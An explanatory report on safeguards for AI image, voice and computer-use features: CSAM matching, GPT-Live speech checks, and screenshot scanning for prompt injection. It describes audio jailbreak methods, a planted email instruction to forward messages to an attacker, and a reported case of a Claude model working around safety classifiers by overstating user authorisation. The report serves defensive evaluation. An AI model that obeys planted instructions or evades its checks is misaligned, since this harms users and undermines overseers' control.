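OpenAI tested the April monitor on 772 images in this risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards, but did not publish the figures or say how many of the images were harmful. If all of them were, precision would be uninformative, as it is on VLSBench, because there would be no harmless images to flag by mistake.

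### Matching known images of child abuse

To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI also uses software that looks for copies of images investigators have already identified.

The software first computes a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the picture. For ordinary file hashes, changing one pixel changes the whole code. Perceptual hashes are designed to stay similar when a picture is resized or saved again, so the software can find near copies by counting the differences between two codes. In a simplified, invented example with eight digits:

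- Known image: 10110010
- Uploaded image: 10110110

The codes differ in one place, so the distance is 1. An unrelated picture's code would typically differ in about four of the eight places. Real codes are much longer, which makes accidental matches far rarer. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial tool that works this way and returns every match in its index with the distance.

OpenAI matches uploads against images flagged by its own child safety team and against a vetted library from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting child abuse. For other developers, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists sources of fingerprints of known child abuse material, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. NCMEC also has a list of known AI-generated abuse images.

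A match is strong evidence because somebody has already examined the original. But matching cannot find an image that nobody has reported yet, including one that a generator has just produced. In 2025, Thorn detected nearly 1.5 million known files on its customers' platforms by matching, and classifiers flagged another 3.8 million files as suspected new material (Thorn, 2026). The second number is less certain because it counts unconfirmed cases.

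### Classifying images that nobody has reported

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for previously unseen abuse images, free to organisations it approves. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the classifier gives each image risk scores so that reviewers can examine the worst first, and separately flags images that may be AI-generated.

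Possessing the material is a crime in most countries, so developers of such classifiers face the testing problem that xAI described in the Dutch court. OpenAI worked with NCMEC, which allowed it to train and test the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases.

In OpenAI's early internal evaluation on user uploads, the new classifier would have flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. These two claims describe the same result. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive:

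- Old tool: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% precision
- New classifier: 100 ÷ 520 ≈ 19% precision

Precision that roughly doubled could have risen from 1% to about 2% or from 40% to about 80%, so the claim does not show how reliable a flag is. Finding "roughly the same number" of abusive images also does not show how many both tools missed.

Three early partners reported their own results, which measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image models, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision for the top scores only. One in four flagged cases led to a ban at invideo AI, which makes video software. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall for one type of image.

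*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's model card as showing that the main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for those images was therefore roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who are outside researchers, praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and call on it to investigate the cause. They expect other classifiers to have similar biases, but nobody can compare them without published figures. According to Tech Policy Press, there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images, and Thorn's and Google's account for most of the use platforms disclose. Until the classifier improves, an operator can catch more abuse images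 of Black children only by lowering the threshold and accepting more false flags.

### Reports, false alarms and privacy

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI reports both uploads of abuse material and requests to generate it. In the first half of 2025 it sent 75,027 reports, up from 947 a year earlier, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The rise may reflect more users, more image uploads and better detection as well as more abuse.

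Anyone who wants to use OpenAI's classifier must be able to review flagged images and report them, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit, offers free software called Coop for both tasks.

Human review matters because automatic reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports in 2025 about images and videos from the public web, which it had scanned before training its models. After human review, it found 4,376 were genuine and withdrew the other 1,093,671, a false alarm rate of 99.6%. Amazon says it scans training data for known material, which suggests that even fingerprint matching can produce many false alarms if the software accepts images that differ too much from the known ones.

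Wrongly flagging a private upload can harm an innocent person. If a parent uploads a photo of a child's rash to ask whether it looks serious, a mistaken flag could lead to a stranger viewing the photo, the loss of the parent's account, or a report to the police. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find or generate abuse material by showing a warning with details of specialist support, removing the conversation and pausing the account for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to closure and a report to the authorities. Starting with a pause limits the damage from a single mistake, though someone who knowingly uploads abuse images should not get a second chance.

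Fingerprint matching intrudes less on privacy than classification because it reveals only whether a picture resembles one already on a list. A classifier analyzes the content of every new photo, including intimate ones that are legal. Some designs reduce the data that the service keeps. According to Hive's documentation, its classifier converts an image into a list of numbers, deletes the original and scores only the numbers. The platform that received the upload still needs the picture if a person is going to review it.

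Better precision therefore protects privacy as well as saving work. In the invented example above, reviewers would see 420 innocent images instead of 900 while finding the same 100 abusive ones. A service could reduce intrusion further by matching every upload against known images and sending unmatched ones to human reviewers only when the classifier gives them a high score. That would miss more new abuse, and with OpenAI's current classifier it would probably miss more of the images that show Black children.

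## ChatGPT Voice: checking speech during a live conversation

A service can hold back a picture until a check has finished, but in a spoken conversation even a short wait is noticeable, and the service can't take back a sentence the user has already heard. OpenAI faces this problem in ChatGPT Voice, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through Voice, dictation and similar features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the July announcement of the models that now power ChatGPT Voice.

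### A chain of models or a single model

The first version of ChatGPT Voice chained three models: a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The request and the reply both existed as text, so an ordinary classifier could check them. But the chain was slow, and each handoff could lose information.

Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. It still works in turns and treats silence as the end of the user's turn, so a brief pause or background noise can make it interrupt. GPT-Live, launched on 8 July 2026, is also a single model, but it is full-duplex, meaning it processes the user's speech continuously while producing its own. It can stay quiet while the user thinks, or stop when the user interrupts.

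A single model can still supply text. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 provides transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. That text may not match the audio exactly, whereas in the chain the synthesiser reads out the text that the classifier has checked. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's voice transcripts may not capture every spoken word.

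On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will retire both Advanced voice and Standard voice, the ChatGPT mode that transcribes speech before responding, as selectable options. Advanced voice will continue to power live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supports them.

### What a transcript keeps and loses

A transcript keeps the speaker's words, which are often all that is needed to check a request. Someone who asks aloud how to forge a prescription uses much the same words as someone who types the question, so the operator can reuse a text classifier it has already tested.

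The rest of the sound is lost, and some of it matters for safety:

| In the sound | In the transcript | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| A child's voice | Only the words | A romantic role-play may be acceptable for an adult but not for a child |
| Someone crying while saying "I'm fine" | "I'm fine" | The caller may need help |
| Two people talking | Possibly one continuous text | Half of a request may come from each person |
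| A reply in the user's own voice | A normal reply | The model is imitating a real person |
| Singing or music | At most the lyrics | The melody may be under copyright |

Some audio models also lose part of this information. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models that compress sound into a fixed set of tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety. Models that use continuous vectors keep more of the tone of voice but give attackers more to manipulate.

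### The GPT-4o safeguards of 2024

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the first safeguards for Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-4o could generate a voice from a short sample, which raised the risk of fraud by impersonation. In rare cases during testing, it also unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, the model exclaims "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

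OpenAI responded by limiting the model to preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It trained the model to use them and built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset as it speaks. If the two don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

The classifier had a recall of 1.0 in OpenAI's tests, so it caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 for English and 0.95 for other languages. To see what that could mean in practice, suppose the English test had contained 100 conversations with a wrong voice and 100 normal ones:

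100 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 104 flagged conversations, about 4 of them normal

That is a false positive rate of about 4%. If only one live conversation in 10,000 had a wrong voice, the system would end roughly 400 normal conversations for each real case. OpenAI did not publish the mix of its test set, so the actual rate may be much lower. The card acknowledges that the system may refuse too often in non-English conversations.

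A voice can also reveal who is speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still name the author of a famous quotation. The released version scored 0.98 on requests it should refuse, up from 0.83 for an early version, and 0.83 on requests it should answer, up from 0.70, so it still wrongly refused some of those. OpenAI also trained it to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, religion or other traits that a voice cannot establish, and to hedge when asked about an accent.

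To check the words spoken, OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's replies, and the system blocked replies in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI also built filters to detect music in the output. In the first limited release, the company instructed the model not to sing.

These safeguards did well when OpenAI converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech. GPT-4o scored 1.0 for avoiding unsafe answers, compared with 0.99 on the typed versions. But synthetic speech is cleaner than most phone calls, and OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that the model's safety weakened with poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions. It gave no rates, so the card does not show how much less safe the model was in those conditions.

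### How GPT-Live acts during a call

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. When it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer the model toward a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

If a student practising Spanish with ChatGPT begins to talk about wanting to die, the system could steer the model toward a supportive answer and show a crisis helpline number on the screen. If the student is a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent. Parents can switch Voice off for a teenager.

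Ending the call is the only one of these measures certain to stop harmful speech, but it could be a bad choice for someone in distress. OpenAI does not list the cases in which it ends a call, except to say that its monitors for biological and chemical risks may interrupt and end one. These monitors can also make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it, and OpenAI can act against those users' accounts.

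GPT-Live passes harder work to a text model, whose own safety training and safeguards apply to that work. At launch, the text model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI planned to replace as newer models appeared. In July, the GPT-Live models could not run code themselves and had few tools, and OpenAI judged that neither model could plausibly reach its "High" risk level without passing work to a text model.

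Developers who use GPT-Live-1 through the API choose the text model themselves, and it can come from another company. The protection on delegated work depends partly on that choice and partly on whether the handoff happens. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that some developers found GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it on. A check that runs only in the text model would not cover such a request.

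OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's preset voices and its safeguards against imitating a real person. Business customers can apply for a custom voice through OpenAI's sales team. Since 31 July, supported GPT-Live audio has carried a SynthID watermark, like the one in ChatGPT's pictures. OpenAI offers a public tool that detects the watermark, which can help someone who receives a suspicious recording but not the person on the call.

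### How much the user hears before a check finishes

People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second. If a system checks a reply every 20 words, each check covers:

20 ÷ 2.5 = 8 seconds of speech

If the model generates speech only as fast as the user hears it, a harmful word at the start of a block plays about 8 seconds before the check begins. The system can avoid this by generating speech faster than the user hears it, or by holding the speech back until the check has finished.

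The check also takes time. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.136 seconds for VoiceShield, a safety classifier for speech. The table assumes that a check on the reply takes 0.14 seconds, and compares playing the first block immediately with staying silent until the result arrives.

| Generation speed | Words per check | Words heard before the first verdict, if played immediately | Silence, if held back |
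|---|---|---|---|
| Same as playback | 20 | 20 | 8.1 seconds |
| Same as playback | 5 | 5 | 2.1 seconds |
| Four times playback | 20 | 5 | 2.1 seconds |
| Four times playback | 5 | 1 or 2 | 0.6 seconds |

When generation runs four times as fast as playback, the user waits only for the first block. The second block of 20 words is ready and checked after about 4.1 seconds, but the user doesn't reach it until 8 seconds into the reply. A system could therefore use a short first block and longer ones afterwards. GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds on average to respond to speech, so even the 0.6-second silence would make it feel slower.

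Short blocks have their own cost because five words are rarely enough to judge. Each check should therefore include the whole reply so far. For a reply of 200 words, checking every 20 words means processing 1,100 words in total:

20 + 40 + … + 200 = 1,100

Checking every 5 words means processing 4,100. Some classifiers can reuse their earlier work, which lowers this cost.

Full-duplex conversation makes it harder to generate speech far ahead, because the system must discard any unplayed speech when the user interrupts. GPT-Live can also change course many times a second, which suggests that it generates speech shortly before playing it. A system could work around this by generating the text of each sentence before its sound, as Qwen3.5-Omni does, and checking the text first. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-Live's checks run or how much speech the system holds back, so outsiders cannot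 tell how many harmful words a user might hear before the system intervenes.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), using two sets of difficult prompts. The first came from real recordings by users who had agreed to share them. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated a response from each model and evaluated the responses for safety. The card does not make clear whether the models received the recordings or the transcripts. If they received transcripts, the test could not measure how tone or noise affected them.

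For the second set, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table gives the safety scores for both sets, with AVM first and GPT-Live second. A score of 1 is best.

| Category | Real prompts, main models | Real prompts, mini models | Synthetic prompts, main models | Synthetic prompts, mini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
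| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
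| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large in every column, but some of the gains probably come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built the real-prompt test around cases in which AVM had not yet given ideal answers, and aimed the synthetic test at its existing models' weak areas. A new model tends to look better on a test made from its predecessor's mistakes, even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. The scores also don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use, because the tests focus on known weaknesses.

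Two scores fell, and OpenAI says that neither drop is statistically significant. The larger one is in emotional reliance, where a user becomes dependent on the AI for support or company. If the scores are shares of safe responses, GPT-Live-1 failed on 18% of these prompts and AVM on 12%, which is half as many failures again. The card does not give the number of prompts. With a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent, a drop of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level only with at least about 270 prompts per model:

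2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 272

A smaller test could easily miss a real decline. "Not significant" here means that the drop may be due to chance, and doesn't establish that the new model is as safe as the old one. The drop is also notable because the test was built from the old model's failures.

On the synthetic prompts, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that its real recordings often include longer histories, ambiguous situations and persistent attempts to steer the model. Emotional reliance would tend to show up in long conversations, so a short invented prompt may miss it. Checking 20 words at a time would probably miss it too, because each sentence can be harmless on its own. OpenAI plans to measure emotional reliance over longer periods now that the product is in use.

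OpenAI replaced GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT with GPT-Live-1.1 in October. Diario TI, citing i-SCOOP's analysis of the new system card, reports that this time the ChatGPT version did significantly worse in four sensitive categories. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* lists them as delicate content, mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty. The first and last probably correspond to the sexual and gore categories in the July card. OpenAI intends to investigate the causes and improve the scores in later releases.

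Emotional reliance has therefore fallen in two successive releases, at least on some of OpenAI's tests, which makes the July drop look less like chance. OpenAI ran at least some of the GPT-Live-1.1 tests without the released product's safeguards, so users may see a smaller decline. The developer version, which reached the API on 19 November, improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, but good results in the API don't guarantee the same for people who use ChatGPT.

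OpenAI also had internal and external testers attack GPT-Live with the surrounding safeguards switched off. They started with a version that had no safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. They tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams and altered audio, among other things. The first round led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, since the model already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. The card calls the resulting mitigations robust but gives no success rates.

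### Attacks and defences on ten open models

Independent researchers can test open models more freely. Feng and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, converted them to speech, and played them to ten open audio models. They tried five kinds of attack and two defences: VoiceShield, which checks the recording before the model receives it, and a system prompt that told the model to be careful.

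All figures in the table are averages over the ten models, in percent. For the last two kinds of attack, the researchers tried 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak text read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
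| Fictional setting | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless speech | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 versions, different ways of speaking | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 versions, altered recordings | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all attacks with explicitly harmful wording, but it made almost no difference when the attacker could try different ways of speaking. The safety prompt worked against every kind of attack, but it also caused the model to refuse almost half of the harmless requests. That would probably drive people away from a product for the public. An operator could accept that refusal rate in a narrow product, such as a line for booking appointments, where few callers ask about anything near a forbidden subject.

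Neither defence added much delay. Only VoiceShield added time directly, about 0.136 seconds, and it saved time on many harmful requests because the main model did not answer them. Replies with the safety prompt also arrived sooner, mostly because they were shorter. A fast response from a defended model can therefore be a refusal.

Delay also affects attackers. Preparing and running 20 spoken versions of a request took about 75 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for a plain one. An attacker with a program and API access can wait that long, but the attack would be much harder for someone talking to ChatGPT in their own voice. Feng and colleagues did not test commercial services or full-duplex models, and their synthetic speech lacks the noise of real calls, so their success rates are not estimates for ChatGPT Voice.

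### Why a model may fail to refuse a risk it has detected

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether audio models comply with disguised requests because they fail to detect the harm or because detecting it does not lead to a refusal. At each layer of six open models, they trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors to separate harmful requests the model had answered from harmless requests it had answered safely. They also estimated, at each layer, the probability that the model would begin its reply with a typical refusal phrase.

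In Qwen2-Audio, the classifier separated the two groups increasingly well in the middle and late layers, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap. It resembles the explanation Wei and colleagues proposed for images.

One weakness in the evidence is that a classifier could partly separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones by how they sound. The harmful requests came from attack benchmarks, some with several speakers or altered sound, while the harmless ones used for training were plain synthetic speech. Similarly, colour statistics alone could predict the labels in one image benchmark. The researchers' defence did work on benchmarks that they had left out of its training, which suggests that it detects more than the quirks of one dataset.

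In that defence, AEGIS, a small classifier in a middle layer gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, small trained components in the later layers push the model toward refusal, more strongly for higher scores. On average, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points. When the test benchmark was not used in training, the share of unsafe answers fell to 2.6%. When the researchers removed the risk score and applied the push to every request, refusals of harmless requests on Qwen2-Audio rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3.

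The defence worked less well than average in some tests. On Voxtral Small, for example, 13.2% of answers on one held-out benchmark were still unsafe, down from 22.8%. Liao and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and adapt. Like the drift corrections for images, it needs access to the model's internals, so developers couldn't add it to GPT-Live.

### Checking the transcript or the audio

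The AEGIS experiments tested transcribing speech with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, as a defence for Qwen2-Audio. This method is similar to the old chain and to the conversion that a vLLM operator can place in front of a text-only model. The results bear directly on the choice between text and audio. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on three sets of attacks and the change in refusals of harmless requests.

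| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Transcribe first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Safety prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Transcribing first was very effective on SACRED-Bench, where several speakers share a conversation. The transcript probably combines their words into the kind of text that the model's safety training covers. On JALMBench, which includes obscured and multilingual requests, transcribing first nearly doubled the share of unsafe answers. Perhaps the recogniser turned speech that the model had barely understood into clear text that was easier to answer. Captions had similarly mixed effects on image safety.

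This experiment changed what the model received. A service can instead transcribe a call only to check it, and leave the audio model as it is. How someone speaks would have little effect on this check, provided the recogniser gets the words right. But an attacker could look for recordings that the recogniser transcribes incorrectly and the main model still interprets correctly. Similarly, an image classifier and a model can receive different versions of the same picture.

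Checking the audio directly can also fail. VoiceShield, which is built on Whisper and takes the recording itself as input, was nearly useless against repeated attempts in different ways of speaking. An audio check needs training on the variation it will meet. Audio checks are strongest where the harm is in the sound. GPT-4o's voice classifier could work because it had only to detect whether the voice matched the preset, which a transcript would not show.

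A sensible system would check both sides of the conversation as text and add small audio classifiers for particular problems, such as the wrong voice or music. Checking the reply is especially useful against disguised requests, as it was with images. But a false alarm from any of these checks may cut someone off mid-sentence. With milder responses, such as steering the reply, GPT-Live can act on doubtful cases without ending the call.

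Audio checks also affect privacy, because a recording can often identify a person when a transcript can't. According to TechRepublic, ChatGPT keeps audio clips from Advanced voice and GPT-Live for 30 days, but deletes Standard voice recordings after transcription unless the user has agreed to share them for training. A check that runs during the call doesn't require storing the audio. Human reviewers investigating a flagged call might need it, though, because a transcript wouldn't show that the caller sounded like a child or that the model had changed its voice.

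## Claude's computer use: scanning screenshots for planted instructions

Anthropic's computer use feature lets Claude operate a desktop by viewing screenshots, moving the pointer and typing. Strangers write much of what Claude sees this way, and any web page or email on the screen can contain planted instructions, known as a prompt injection. Anthropic therefore scans the screenshots for them automatically.

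### From screenshot to click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions that Claude can request, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in. Claude never connects to the computer itself. The developer's application carries out the actions in a loop:

1. The application sends Claude the user's task and the list of actions.
2. Claude replies with one or more actions, usually starting with a screenshot.
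3. The application performs them, ideally on an isolated virtual machine, and sends back the results. The result of a screenshot is an image.
4. Claude works out from the image where to click and gives the position in pixels. The loop repeats until Claude answers in text without requesting another action.

When using a computer, Claude sees the screen as a series of still screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which introduced the feature in 2024, compares this to a flipbook and warns that Claude can miss notifications that appear only briefly.

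A screenshot captures everything visible, including the page the user wants, the adverts beside it, the comments below it and perhaps an email preview in the corner. The model processes all of it in the same sequence as the user's request. Language models have no barrier between commands and data like the one database software can use to stop text typed into a form from running as a command.

### Why an ordinary page can be an attack

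Most of the image checks described so far look for harmful requests or images from the user. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, the attacker may never have used the service, and the image usually shows a normal web page.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an August 2026 announcement, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to the attacker. People write "forward these emails" at work every day, so a classifier that looks for violence or nudity would not flag the instruction. Suspending the account would punish the user, who is the victim of the attack.

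The scanner has to work out who wrote an instruction and whether it is meant for the model. This is hard because web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as "Enter your postcode" or "Accept the terms to continue", and Claude has to follow many of them to finish a task.

The scanner also gets many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless screenshots and a task takes 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

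1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

If every flag ended the task, more than a fifth of harmless tasks would fail.

### Training, scanning and asking the user

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes three layers of defence. During training, Anthropic shows Claude planted instructions in simulated web pages and applications, and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Security researchers keep attacking the system to find weaknesses. In deployment, classifiers scan the content that reaches Claude for hidden text, instructions inside images and deceptive buttons or dialogs.

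The classifiers run alongside the main model, add almost no delay and cost the developer nothing extra. Anthropic calls them probes, a word Zhang and colleagues use for small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A design like that would explain the short delay.

Claude can continue the task after a flag, but the system steers it to check whether the instruction really came from the user before acting on it. For example, if Claude is filling in an expense form and the page includes a request for the employee's email password, Claude should stop and ask the user. If the flag was a false alarm, the user confirms the instruction and loses a few seconds.

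This response is mild enough to make frequent false alarms tolerable, but it works only if Claude heeds the warning and the user reads the question before approving. Anthropic still warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web pages or images that conflict with the user's instructions, and it advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data whether or not the scan is on.

Developers can opt out by contacting Anthropic's support team. Anthropic says it allows this because the protection does not suit every use, such as one with no person available to answer.

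### Screenshots from a developer's own tool

Many developers define their own screenshot and click tools instead of using Anthropic's. In May 2026, Anthropic said that the classifiers did not run on requests from such tools, and offered a form for developers who wanted the classifiers. It was still exploring how to extend the protection. The current documentation describes the scan only for Anthropic's own tools.

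Two applications could therefore send Claude the same screenshot and get different protection. A developer who reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock with a custom tool might get no scan, since in-line guardrails skip tool results. Sending each screenshot to the guardrail directly would help only partly, because a web page often shows far more than the 100 words the image filter evaluates.

Anthropic's own tools are the simpler choice for a developer who wants the scan. For tasks that stay inside web pages, the *Browser use tool* gives Claude a page's text and structure as well as screenshots, and the classifiers scan both.

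### The two checks in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension for paying users. It works with the user's existing logins, so a successful attack could reach the user's accounts. Anthropic runs one check on incoming content and another on the actions Claude is about to take.

The incoming check scans the results whenever Claude reads a page or opens an email. If it detects a likely attack, it warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to ask the user.

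The action check runs before each step, such as opening a new site or entering text. A classifier compares the step with the user's original request and blocks it if the two do not match. This check can stop an attack even if nothing has recognised it. In the email example, the incoming check might miss the hidden sentence, but the action check could still block the forwarding because it is not part of drafting replies.

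The action check is weaker when the harmful step resembles the task. If a user asks Claude to order printer ink and a planted instruction sends it to a fraudulent shop, the purchase still matches the request.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the action check can see the latest screenshot. This helps it distinguish a click on "Send" from a click on "Save draft", which may differ only in their position on the screen. But the screenshot can also contain an attacker's text, which could mislead the check as well as Claude. Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot in its record of the check, so private information on the page may be stored.

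The agent itself can also weaken a check on its actions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related incidents, in which the model was trying to complete the user's task, made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. An action check should therefore rely on the user's own messages for what the user wants, not on the agent's account of them.

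### Attack success rates on the desktop

Anthropic publishes results for attacks on the model with and without its safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the desktop results in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Extended thinking | Standard thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
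| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The Opus 4.6 result is for the model without safeguards, so the other results probably are too. Mythos Preview's rate is about 40 times lower than Opus 4.6's.

One attempt is a generous assumption, because an attacker can revise a planted instruction as often as they like. According to VentureBeat, after 200 attempts the attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would have been enough to succeed about 98% of the time:

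1 − 0.822^20 ≈ 98%

Some test scenarios must therefore have withstood repeated attacks, while others were easy to attack successfully. The two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected just three more of them, so their benefit is hard to estimate.

### Attack success rates in the browser

Anthropic first evaluated Claude in Chrome with a test from the extension's 2025 pilot. By August 2026, no attack in that test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and the action check, so Anthropic retired the test.

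The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Against the models alone, they succeeded 17.6% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 3.8% on Opus 5. With the probes and the action check, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic examined the successful attacks and judged them all low in severity.

These rates count only attacks that reached the model, since Claude sometimes completes a task without opening the page that contains the planted text. If 100 pages contained an attack, Claude opened 60 of them and 3 attacks worked, the reported rate would be 5%, although attacks worked on only 3% of all the pages. The share of attacks that reach the model differs between models, so two models with the same rate may not be equally safe.

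The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the choice of attacks. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% on the older test in November 2025 and cautioned that this was still a meaningful risk. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best probes of that time had a rate of 16.7%, less than one percentage point below its rate without probes. Most of the later progress must have come from better models, retrained probes and the new action check. The published figures do not separate the effects of the last two.

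The zeros for the newest models could prove just as temporary. Anthropic adds every attack that succeeds against a current model to a library it uses to train models and safeguards, so these should do best against attacks similar to those in the library. The same caution applies to the rate of under 0.08% that Anthropic gives for Opus 4.8 in Chrome, which comes from internal tests that combine known techniques.

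The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the model's system card, which reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, then at 95% confidence the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Even a very low success rate can matter when an attacker plants an instruction on a public page. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.3% obeyed, about 30 users would be affected.

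### Other developers and outside tests

Few comparable figures exist for other companies' agents. According to a VentureBeat comparison from around June 2026, Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks through connected apps. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used a public test of 97 agent tasks. Customers cannot tell whether a company that publishes no rate has a safer agent than one that does.

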